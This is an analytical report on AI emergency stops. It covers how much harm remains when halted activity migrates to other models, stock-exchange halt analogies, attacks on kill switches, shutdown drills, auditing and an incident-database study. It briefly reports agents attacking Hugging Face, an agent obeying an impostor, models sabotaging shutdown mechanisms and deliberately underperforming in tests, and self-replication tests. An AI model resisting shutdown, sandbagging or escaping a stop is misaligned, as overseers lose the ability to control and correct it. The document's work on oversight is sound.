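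There is much less evidence about agents that keep themselves running after a stop. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that two leading models succeeded in over 60% of its simplified self-replication tests, but it considered any attempt unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents took over machines at other organisations, but the models driving them ran at OpenAI, where the company could stop them.

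### How much harm remains

Three quantities determine how much a stop achieves: its coverage, c; the share of the halted activity that resumes elsewhere, m; and how harmful the resumed activity is compared with before, q. As a fraction of the original harm, what remains is:

remaining harm = (1 − c) + c × m × q

The first part, 1 − c, is the activity the stop never reached. The second part is the activity that came back after the stop halted it.

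Suppose a stop reaches 90% of the activity. Half of what it halts resumes on another model, where it is 60% as harmful because that model is less capable:

(1 − 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37

So 37% of the harm remains. An official who looked only at coverage would have expected 10%.

The next table shows how various countermeasures would change this result and which quantity each countermeasure affects. The size of each improvement is invented.

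| Countermeasure | What it changes | Harm remaining (37% without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Listing every deployment and sending the stop to all of them | c rises from 0.9 to 1 | 30% |
| Disabling automatic switching and revoking the agent's credentials | m falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 23.5% |
| Agent identifiers that let other providers recognise and refuse a halted agent | m falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 31.6% |
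| Chip licences that also cover open-weight copies | m falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 31.6% |
| Safeguards and monitoring at the second provider | q falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 23.5% |
| Repairs by potential victims that halve the damage from any attack | Both parts of the sum | 18.5% |

In this example, 30% of the harm remains even if the stop covers every deployment. Once a stop covers most deployments, its owner may prevent more harm by closing the routes around it than by extending it to the last few. Repairs by potential victims reduce harm the most because they also limit the damage from activity that the stop never reached.

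The formula also leaves out time. If the halted activity takes ten days to resume elsewhere and the stop lasts 30 days, the activity runs for only two-thirds of that period. The average value of m falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, and the harm remaining over the month falls from 37% to 28%. A slow route is therefore less useful to an attacker, even if it eventually works.

In principle, a stop can increase total harm. A provider's own service has safeguards, logs and staff who look for misuse, and a copy on a private server may have none of these, so q, the harm of resumed activity relative to before, can be greater than 1. Total harm rises only if m × q is greater than 1, where m is the share of halted activity that resumes. If half resumes, that half would have to be more than twice as harmful as before.

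### How close the substitutes are

The value of q depends heavily on what else is available. On 16 June 2026, Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it, and according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

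Other estimates are similar. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about four months behind the leading ones. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

A stop becomes less useful once open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, match the withdrawn model. Withdrawing a model on the day of its release may deny people its most advanced abilities for several months, but withdrawing a year-old model achieves much less because open-weight models have probably caught up. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release, which was nearly ideal timing by this measure. Z.ai's founder claimed in June that his company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, even a permanent withdrawal would have delayed access to those abilities by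 less than a year.

The value of q for a given stop depends on which ability prompted it. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the vulnerabilities in the government's evidence, q was close to 1 for those tasks. For a long attack that only Fable 5 could complete, q would have been close to zero.

A fairly small loss of capability can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes, because its tasks have many steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of its tasks (0.95²⁰), while one that is right 90% of the time finishes 12% (0.90²⁰). The difference shrinks if agents can notice and correct their mistakes, or if an attacker can keep trying.

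A substitute model that is less capable in general can still be more useful to an attacker whom the original model would have refused, if its safeguards are weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help agents develop ways to exploit software flaws, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 did seem harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks.

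### What happened to usage in June 2026

The withdrawal of Fable 5 should be a good opportunity to measure m, because a popular model became unavailable in one evening and stayed unavailable for over two weeks. The best available figures are weak. They come from a post on a personal website, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), which tracked traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. The last column below is the total multiplied by Anthropic's share.

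| Week | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| 9–15 June, when Anthropic released and withdrew Fable 5 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points, or about 15%, in two weeks. GLM's share rose to 6.7% in the same period, and *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost.

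The daily figures in the same post make that doubtful. GLM models handled about 63 billion tokens a day before the withdrawal, and 42, 36 and 50 billion on the three days after it, 13 to 15 June. Two of those days were a weekend, but the Monday was also below average. Traffic jumped to 262 billion on 16 June and 600 billion on 17 June, as GLM-5.2 became available, and later settled at around 330 billion. If many programs or users had switched to GLM as soon as Fable 5 was withdrawn, the rise should have started on 13 June.

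The timing of the launch makes it hard to separate the two causes. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that Zhipu launched the model one day after the withdrawal, while businesses around the world were reconsidering their dependence on American technology. Some experts told Reuters that the restrictions had increased demand for GLM-5.2. But the model also cost about a sixth as much as leading American models, which is a good reason to try it even without the restrictions.

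Cheap new models can attract users even when no other model has been stopped. Geo News cites a RAND study of website traffic in 135 countries, which found that the market share of language models from China rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A fair estimate of migration in June would have to subtract the shift that GLM-5.2 would have caused without a stop.

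Anthropic's own traffic was still about a fifth higher in the last week of June than in the week before Fable 5 came out. Many Fable 5 users may have gone back to Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, which they had been using a few days earlier. The traffic figures can't confirm this, because AI use was growing generally. If so, most of the activity that moved stayed with Anthropic, which had carried out the stop and whose safeguards and monitoring still applied.

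The data has other problems. The weekly table gives GLM a share of zero in early June, although 63 billion tokens a day would have been nearly 2%. OpenRouter's data covers only developers who use that service, which leaves out the Claude.ai website and companies with direct contracts. *Quantitative Analysis* acknowledges that it cannot distinguish automatic switching from manual switching by developers.

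Most importantly, none of these figures separates harmful activity from ordinary work. Even a perfect count of the tokens that moved would only give m for Fable 5's users as a whole, nearly all of whom were presumably doing nothing wrong. The value for the few attackers could be very different.

### What happens when one stock exchange stops

Stock exchanges provide better measurements. Several American exchanges trade the same shares, so when one stops, traders can send their orders to another.

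On 8 July 2015, a technical fault led the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) to suspend all trading for 3 hours and 38 minutes. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) found that investors still traded $87.3 billion of NYSE-listed shares that day, within the year's normal range of $65 billion to $126 billion. Trading moved to other exchanges, so m was probably close to 1. After the NYSE reopened, its share of trading stayed low for the rest of the afternoon.

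The replacement markets were somewhat worse. The average gap between the best buying and selling prices, which is a cost to traders, widened by 47% around the time of the suspension, and the value of shares on offer at the best prices fell by 20%. The gap increased most for smaller companies' shares. NYSE had more often been the only exchange offering the best price for those shares, and a stop is harder to get round where there are few good substitutes.

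Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides (2011), in *When a halt is not a halt*, studied delays that, unlike technical faults, were meant to be protective. NYSE held back a share's opening because buy and sell orders were badly out of balance. Trading continued elsewhere, with extremely high costs and volatility, but those trades also helped the market find a reasonable price and made trading smoother once NYSE opened. Migration therefore partly defeated the halt but also helped achieve its purpose.

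The most serious case was on 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. About 14% of securities fell further than the market as a whole, some of them to one cent. An NYSE mechanism slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving too fast, while other exchanges continued trading as normal. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two main US market regulators, describes two views of the mechanism's effect. Some people suggested that orders moved from NYSE to exchanges that would execute them immediately but had too few buyers, which drove prices down further. Others believed that the slowdown attracted buyers and limited the fall. The report treats the first view as a hypothesis to investigate and does not decide between the two.

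Five weeks later, before the question was settled, the SEC (2010) approved a rule under which a 10% change in a share's price within five minutes would pause trading in that share for five minutes on every American exchange. The rule first applied to S&P 500 companies. The chairman, Mary Schapiro, said it would "ensure that all markets pause simultaneously". The United States already had circuit breakers for the whole market, but the fall on 6 May had not been large enough to trigger them. NYSE now lists their thresholds as daily falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. The first two halt trading for at least 15 minutes, and the third ends it for the day.

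An equivalent rule for AI would have every provider refuse the same agent, or the same kind of request, at the same moment. The exchanges' experience suggests that this is the right aim, but it would be much harder to achieve:

- The exchanges are few, registered and under the same regulators. AI models also run on private servers and in countries where an American order has no force.
- A share is the same on every exchange, so anyone can tell which trades have to stop. Providers would have to recognise that a request on one model continues work that another provider has halted.
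- Trading halts usually last minutes, which may be too short for anyone to build a way around them. Anthropic's withdrawal lasted over two weeks, and a dangerous model might have to stay off for months.

Trading is also a useful activity that regulators want to resume quickly. Some of the trading that moved in the NYSE cases did good, whereas an attack on a hospital has no benefit when it moves to another model. The exchange data are therefore good evidence that activity moves quickly when the alternatives are already connected, but no one can use them to predict the value of m for an AI system.

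### Why companies keep a second provider

After the June withdrawal, many companies learned to prepare for the loss of a model. In its *First Take* on the AI Kill Switch Act, the research firm Gartner tells companies to adopt a "don't-trust-the-vendor" architecture. It recommends that each company have its own gateway, so that it can replace one provider's model with another's or with an open-source model on its own servers. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio also advises against unnecessary dependence on a single provider.

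This advice is sensible for a hospital or a bank, but it also allows activity to continue after a stop. If every deployer follows it, most activity will soon resume after a model is withdrawn, including whatever prompted the withdrawal. The AI Kill Switch Act contains the same tension, because the measures it lists include moving dependent operations to a backup.

Companies can have both continuity and a working stop if their systems distinguish between the reasons for a failed request. There are three common reasons, and each calls for a different response:

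- The provider has an outage, or has withdrawn a model because of a legal dispute. The company's agent has done nothing wrong, and switching is fine.
- The model has a dangerous fault. The company can move its work to another model, but should first check that the second model doesn't share the fault.
- Someone has halted this particular agent because of what it was doing. It must not continue on any model until a person has reviewed it.

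A provider that suspends the pump maker's account should therefore state the reason in a form the gateway can recognise. In June, Netlify's customers may have gone hours without an explanation for their errors, and a gateway would have had no stated reason to act on. If the reason is missing, the gateway could restore harmless work at once and hold the rest. The purchasing agent could keep checking invoices through the second provider, but it could not use the payments account until a manager approved the change.

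Holding the rest costs money. Suppose the pump maker has ten ordinary outages a year and each wait for a manager costs $500, for a total of $5,000. If waiting prevents a runaway agent from doing $50,000 of damage once every five years, it saves an average of $10,000 a year and is worth the cost. A company whose agents only summarise documents would probably decide that it isn't.

The gateway can also improve the company's own stop. All of the agent's requests pass through it, so blocking the agent there cuts it off from every provider's models at once, but only if the program and its helpers have no other way to reach a model. Gartner expects clients and insurers to ask companies whether they could stop an AI system whose provider has been shut down or has lost control of it. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79%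 lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. A company in that position makes its agents even harder to stop if it adds a second provider.

Withdrawing a model also affects some companies more than others. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few leading models, while large ones can afford a wider range. A withdrawal may therefore stop a small firm's harmless agent while a large firm's faulty agent keeps running on another model.

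### Whether a partial stop is worth having

Some people consider partial stops futile. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Ansari cites research by Gomes concluding that restricting open-weight models without controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. He also cites Alexander's argument that efficient open-weight models have made control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete.

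These stops can still be useful even though some activity moves to deployments they do not cover. If 37% of the harm remains, a stop still averts 63%. In the earlier example, stopping a run was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 0.99%, and the smaller benefit raises that threshold only to about 1.6%.

A stop can be useful even if it only delays an attack. Stopping Hugging Face's attackers for one day would have given defenders time to close the flaws. If Hugging Face had left the flaws open, the agents could have continued the next day from wherever they were running.

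A better argument for futility is that harmful deployments are more likely than harmless ones to switch to another model. Suppose a provider withdraws a model from 1,000 deployments, of which 10 are harmful. If 15% of the harmless deployments and 80% of the harmful ones switch, the withdrawal ends about 840 harmless deployments and only two harmful ones. This pattern seems likely whenever the harm is deliberate, because determined attackers have the strongest reason to prepare alternatives. Cutting off only the attackers' accounts would also end two harmful deployments, without disrupting the 990 harmless ones.

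People responsible for an accident, by contrast, have no reason to restart the activity elsewhere once they know what is happening. The pump maker doesn't want fifty thousand bearings, and OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face. The main dangers are automatic restarts, automatic switching and helpers that nobody has found, and the deployer can disable all of these in advance. For accidents, m could therefore be close to zero, and even a stop at a single company may be enough.

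Partial stops are weakest where a single success would be catastrophic. Suppose 100 groups are each using an AI model to try to cause the same disaster, and each has an independent 10% chance of success. At least one will almost certainly succeed. If a stop leaves 37 groups able to continue with their chances unchanged, the probability that at least one succeeds is still 98% (1 − 0.9³⁷). If a stop instead reduces the number of groups from ten to four, the probability falls from 65% to 34%, which is a worthwhile reduction.

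Perez recommends both better ways to stop AI systems and separate safeguards for when a stop fails. Such safeguards matter most for dangers that many people could cause with models already in circulation. Once a model's parameters are public, a stop can still remove the most convenient way to use it, but preventing the disaster then depends mainly on protecting the likely targets and on deciding, before the next release, whether to publish the parameters.

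## Wrongful stops, attacks on the switch, and how to test it

A stop that reaches every deployment can still do harm if it was unnecessary or if an intruder controls the switch. A working switch is also useless if the people with access to it don't use it when a stop is needed.

### A needless stop at three organisations

In a hypothetical case, a hospital, a bank and a four-person accountancy firm all depend on the same model. At 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, its provider withdraws it everywhere because of an alarm that turns out to be false, then restores it the next morning.

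The hospital uses the model to sort 600 patient messages a day by urgency. Without it, messages stay in order of arrival, and one about chest pain waits behind dozens of requests for repeat prescriptions. Nobody notices for the first hour, because staff assume the "urgent" folder is empty because the afternoon is quiet.

The bank uses the model to review card payments that its fixed rules flag as suspicious, about 800 an hour. Its staff can review only 60 an hour, so by eight in the evening 4,440 payments are waiting. If the bank releases them all, some of the money goes to fraudsters. If it holds them, honest customers can't pay for fuel or a hotel room.

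The accountancy firm has 40 tax returns due at midnight. Nobody there knew that its bookkeeping software uses the model to prepare them. The staff have to prepare the returns by hand instead, and they finish six.

A provider that counts only its own lost sales will underestimate the harm of a needless stop and set the threshold for stopping too low. The losses also occur everywhere at once, so a bank can't borrow fraud reviewers from a rival with the same backlog. The Indian Express warns that because power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected, abruptly shutting down AI systems could disrupt daily life and might even make cyberattacks easier.

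A second vendor's model may help, but not if the stop covers the whole industry or if every other customer switches to the same vendor. Each organisation therefore also needs a fallback that works without AI:

- The hospital's screens show that sorting is off, and an automatic reply tells patients with urgent symptoms to telephone. Nurses sort the messages with a printed checklist. At 30 seconds each, a full day's messages take five hours of work, or one hour for five nurses.
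- The bank approves small flagged payments to shops the customer has used before, and holds large ones until the customer confirms them by text message. Staff review the remaining 50 an hour.
- The accountancy firm keeps its clients' records and deadlines outside the software. When the model fails, it prepares the most urgent returns by hand and asks for extensions on the rest.

All of these work less well than the model. The bank will let some fraud through, and the firm may still miss deadlines. But these methods are good enough for a day or two if the staff have practised them, because a nurse who hasn't sorted messages for two years will be slow.

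Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that organisations should prepare by identifying which critical processes contain an AI model, which provider each one relies on, and what data and systems are connected to it. The accountancy firm would have had to ask its software supplier for this information.

Whoever orders a stop can also limit the damage it causes. The California government report discussed below recommends using the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lifting the order once the imminent danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In the invented case, the provider could have kept the model running for hospitals while it checked the alarm.

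### Malware in the safety controllers

An attacker could disable a kill switch, removing the protection that everyone relies on, or take control of it and shut down a service at will.

In 2017, intruders attacked the computers that control automatic safety shutdowns at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, known as Triton, could reprogram a type of Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers.

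According to FireEye, the security company that investigated the attack, some controllers detected a mismatch between the programs on their redundant processors and shut the plant down safely. The attack came to light when the owner looked for the cause. FireEye concluded that the intruders had probably triggered the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

If the controllers had not checked themselves, the plant might have run for months without working protection. An AI kill switch should likewise raise an alarm when somebody changes its program, settings or list of authorised users. Making it fail closed, as the controllers did, prevents an attacker from quietly disabling it, but even clumsy tampering can then cause a needless stop.

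Triconex controllers also have a physical key that determines whether anyone can reprogram them. At the Saudi plant, someone had left the key in the position that allowed reprogramming. A defence that depends on people returning a key to the right position needs regular checks as much as the software does.

### An agent that obeyed an impostor

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes a second case, which needed no malware. An AI agent took instructions through the chat service Discord. Someone other than its owner asked for privileged actions, and the agent replied that such requests had to come from the owner. That person then changed their display name to the owner's and opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation or its earlier suspicions. The agent accepted the false identity and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and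 reassign administrator access.

This agent was easy to stop, but the model identified its owner largely from a name and a tone of voice, according to Perez. The agent program, not the model, should have identified the owner by checking something the stranger could not change, such as the permanent account number behind the display name or a digital signature. The program should also have kept its record of suspicious requests across channels.

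A separate control channel would help against both attacks. The pump maker's staff talk to the purchasing agent in an ordinary chat, where suppliers' messages may also appear. A stop order should arrive through a different service, with its own accounts and credentials, that neither the agent nor the suppliers can use. An intruder who takes over the chat still can't operate the switch. The separation would also protect the switch's settings from an intruder who takes over the agent's server.

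Requiring several approvers also helps, as it does for the keys to licensed chips, but the number should depend on the action. Pausing the purchasing agent for an hour does little harm, so one authenticated employee should be able to do it. Deleting its files or transferring its administrator rights may be impossible to undo, so those actions should require two. Someone who stole one employee's credentials could then pause the agent but not delete its files or take it over.

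Strict authentication can also delay a real emergency stop. If the purchasing manager loses her phone on the night of the bearings orders, she may be unable to prove who she is. The company could let the night-shift supervisor pause the agent on her behalf, then confirm her identity before doing anything more drastic.

### Switches that nobody presses

On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Anyone there was allowed to press it, and it would have worked. A few riders tried to help him in other ways. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

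Training alone doesn't solve the problem. Airlines generally require pilots to climb away and try again (a go-around) if their landing approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high near the runway. The Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

Pilots know the rule in advance, practise the manoeuvre and have their own lives at stake. However, most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so pilots probably learn from experience that they can continue. An engineer on call for an AI service may likewise learn to ignore alarms. If 99% of alarms are false, ignoring one is nearly always harmless, whereas stopping the service means having to explain the interruption to a manager.

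The 3% figure is strong evidence that a written rule and a working control don't ensure that anyone will act. It doesn't predict how many AI alarms people would ignore, and a go-around has risks of its own. OpenAI's staff had a similar choice after the first alert in June and left the test running.

Perez gives further reasons not to depend on a human supervisor. People tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and their attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them. They may also override a machine when it is right, so human judgement can cause needless stops as well as missed ones. Green studied 41 policies for human oversight and concluded that they relied on a check that people cannot perform.

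This strengthens the case for automatic pauses, because the agent stays paused if nobody responds. Where a pause could injure someone, a person may still have to decide whether to stop the agent. That person needs a clear rule and a promise that they won't be punished for stopping it in good faith.

Companies should also count the times when a stop was warranted but didn't happen. Flight recorders capture unstable approaches even when the plane lands safely, so airlines can measure how often pilots should have aborted a landing but didn't. An AI company could likewise record every alarm that met its conditions for a stop, whether anyone acted, and what happened next.

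### What to measure in a drill

A company can test its switch by using it when there is no emergency. A test copy of the system is a safe place to begin, but it won't contain the live system's forgotten helpers, old credentials and half-finished payments, so the company eventually has to stop real agents. It can start with one agent at a quiet hour, with the fallback staffed and somebody ready to call off the drill.

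Suppose the pump maker now uses agents in several departments, with 50 programs, helpers and scheduled jobs in total. The company stops all 50 and records four measures.

| Measure | What to count | The pump maker's result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Time from the trigger to the end of the last process | 40 seconds for the first 46 processes, 26 minutes for the last one confirmed |
| Share confirmed stopped | Processes that independent evidence shows have stopped, divided by all processes | 47 of 50, or 94% |
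| False-stop rate | Needless stops during ordinary operation | 2 in six months |
| Time to restore | Time from the decision to restart until normal work resumes | 3 hours |

Of the three processes missing from the second row, one was still running, and there was no evidence of whether the other two had stopped. The company should treat all three as running. It should also compare its list of 50 processes with the model provider's usage records, because a process missing from the list can't lower the score.

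The company has to measure the false-stop rate during ordinary operation, since every stop in a drill is deliberate. It should report this rate alongside the time to halt, because a more sensitive trigger halts the system sooner but causes more false stops. Time to restore also matters, because staff who know that a restart takes three days will hesitate to press the button.

The drill should include attempts to misuse the switch. A tester could send a stop order with an invalid signature, which the system should reject, or start a harmless helper without telling the response team to see whether they find it. The staff who would have to work without the model should also practise sorting messages by hand for an hour, to test whether the hospital's checklist works.

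### What a run of clean drills proves

Suppose the switch has an unknown probability p of failing each time somebody uses it. If the drills are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

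p ≈ 3/n

After 60 drills without a failure, the company can say only that the failure rate is probably below 5%, because a switch with a 5% failure rate would still have a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 (0.95⁶⁰).

| Clean drills | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Time needed at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 weeks |
| 60 | 5% | 14 months |
| 300 | 1% | Nearly 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |

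These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. A single failure in 60 drills raises the limit to just under 8%.

Old drills also become less relevant when the system changes. If the pump maker replaces its agent program after the 40th drill, only the last 20 have tested the new version, and the limit based on those 20 is 14%. Automating parts of the test would help, because a program could create and revoke a test credential hundreds of times a day and soon give a tight limit for that step. This would provide little evidence about whether staff can find a missing helper.

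### Why a real emergency is likely to go worse

The calculation assumes that emergencies resemble drills. In a planned drill, the right people are awake, the network works and nobody is attacking the switch. A real stop may be needed on a Saturday night, during a fault that has also disabled the monitoring, and sixty drills in office hours hardly test that situation.

An agent that cooperates in a drill may also resist shutdown under other conditions. Perez reports that in over 100,000 trials on 13 models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in their standing instructions instead of the user's message. The tasks were contrived, but the trials show that a small change in set-up can alter the result, so a drill with one cooperative agent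 isn't enough. Researchers have also shown that some models can deliberately underperform in a test.

Most importantly, a drill usually begins with an order to stop, so it doesn't test whether staff would decide to stop the system themselves. A drill of this kind would show that pilots can fly a go-around (abandon a landing and climb away), but not whether they would choose to. If a company's switch works 95% of the time but staff use it in only half of the emergencies that require it, it stops 47.5% of them (0.5 × 0.95). Raising the switch's reliability to 99% adds only two percentage points, while persuading staff to use it in 80% of those emergencies adds 28.5.

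A more realistic drill therefore starts with an unexpected alert and ambiguous evidence. The company can also disable one control beforehand, such as the service that revokes credentials, to see whether staff can work around it. It would probably learn more from a few drills like this than from another dozen scheduled ones, although the results would be harder to use in the 3/n calculation.

### Who checks the results

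No major AI developer appears to have published the results of a shutdown drill. Perez found that none of the leading developers' safety frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running. He also cites a review of 30 deployed agents, which found that the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety results. The closest substitutes for drill results are accounts of real emergencies, such as OpenAI's report on the July incident.

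A company that tests its own switch can choose an easy drill and keep a bad result private. California has been considering independent checks since 18 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order convening a group of experts. The proposals before the group included a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis", according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order also sped up two new laws: SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which establishes a registry and standards for AI auditors.

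California's Government Operations Agency published its report in November after consulting the experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The report recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down, as summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

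Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, describes the proposed shutdown tests in more detail. Developers would work with cloud companies to prepare procedures for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test the procedures periodically, partly to check that a model cannot resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Models already running on independent outside servers are still difficult to disable, according to the newspaper.

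An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract may hesitate to fail that developer. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report recommends that the state license auditors, be able to revoke their licenses, and consider assigning them to companies itself. Auditors would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings.

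These protections are sensible, and who assigns the auditor may matter most. For a shutdown test, the auditor should also choose the time without warning the response team, and have access to cloud companies' records to look for processes the developer missed. The state would need to set pass marks for the time to halt and the share of processes confirmed stopped. Otherwise, a developer could pass with a thoroughly documented but slow procedure.

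The recommendations are not binding. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation by late November, which Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he left office.

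## Who may order a stop, and what has stopped harmful systems so far

A drill can show how well a switch works, but not how often people stop harmful AI systems in practice. *The Law of Stop* seems to contain the only large study of that question. The study draws on the AI Incident Database, the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms.

### What has stopped harmful systems

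Perez started with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and set aside 80 to develop his method. He used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify the other 1,400 independently from the incident reports. The classifications covered whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system and, if nothing did, what could have. Perez resolved differences between the models' answers himself or by rules he had fixed beforehand. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

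In 972 of these incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. This count includes incidents in which the system was stopped only after the harm was over. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then went back to its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days.

The other 241 systems stopped in five ways:

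| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

In 2016, Microsoft took its own chatbot, Tay, offline within a day because it had begun producing racist output. In 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX because its flight-control software had contributed to two deadly accidents. A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Built-in technical stops, which most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", were the rarest kind.

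Perez coded all 972 systems that kept running as possible to stop. In 340 cases, somebody had a working way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing. Usually a way to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal power to require its use. One example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias for years, but no institution was responsible for suspending it.

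The pattern reverses for agents:

| Kind of system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces an output and does not act | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Acts over many steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

Of the 30 agents in the third row, for which the technology was missing, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. The row therefore mostly shows how hard it is to stop a moving machine before it hits someone. A company can usually stop a purchasing agent with technology it already has, such as by revoking the agent's credentials, and six cases are too few to show how often that fails.

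Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data end in May 2026, so they leave out the attack on Hugging Face.

### How far to trust these figures

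The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm is rarely reported. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that four out of five attempts to stop an AI system fail, and it is weak evidence of how often a stop was needed.

For about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible for only about 60%. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which both models had agreed, deliberately choosing harder cases, and corrected five.

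The finding that authority is usually missing also depends on a coding rule. Perez had the models count deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as lacking authority, because the main thing missing was a cross-border legal duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases coded as lacking authority. Without those 249, authority was missing in 257 cases and technology in 126, so missing authority is still about twice as common. But counting the 249 as lacking technology, on the ground that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, would reduce the share lacking authority to 41% of the 632 cases.

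The low number of stops is a more reliable result. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop. The split between authority and technology is much less certain, although there are clearly gaps in both.

### Laws that already provide for a stop

Perez's survey covers 40 laws, standards and company frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and three of those are aimed at an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, the older of two South Korean laws, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

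| Law | Who may or must act | Trigger | Does it reach a running system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 14(4)(e) | The person a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system | That person's judgement | Yes, through a built-in stop button or similar procedure |
| EU AI Act, article 26(5) | The deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system | Reason to consider that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed | Only the deployer's own use |
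| EU AI Act, article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission may require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The Commission considers it necessary | Only the model's availability on the market |
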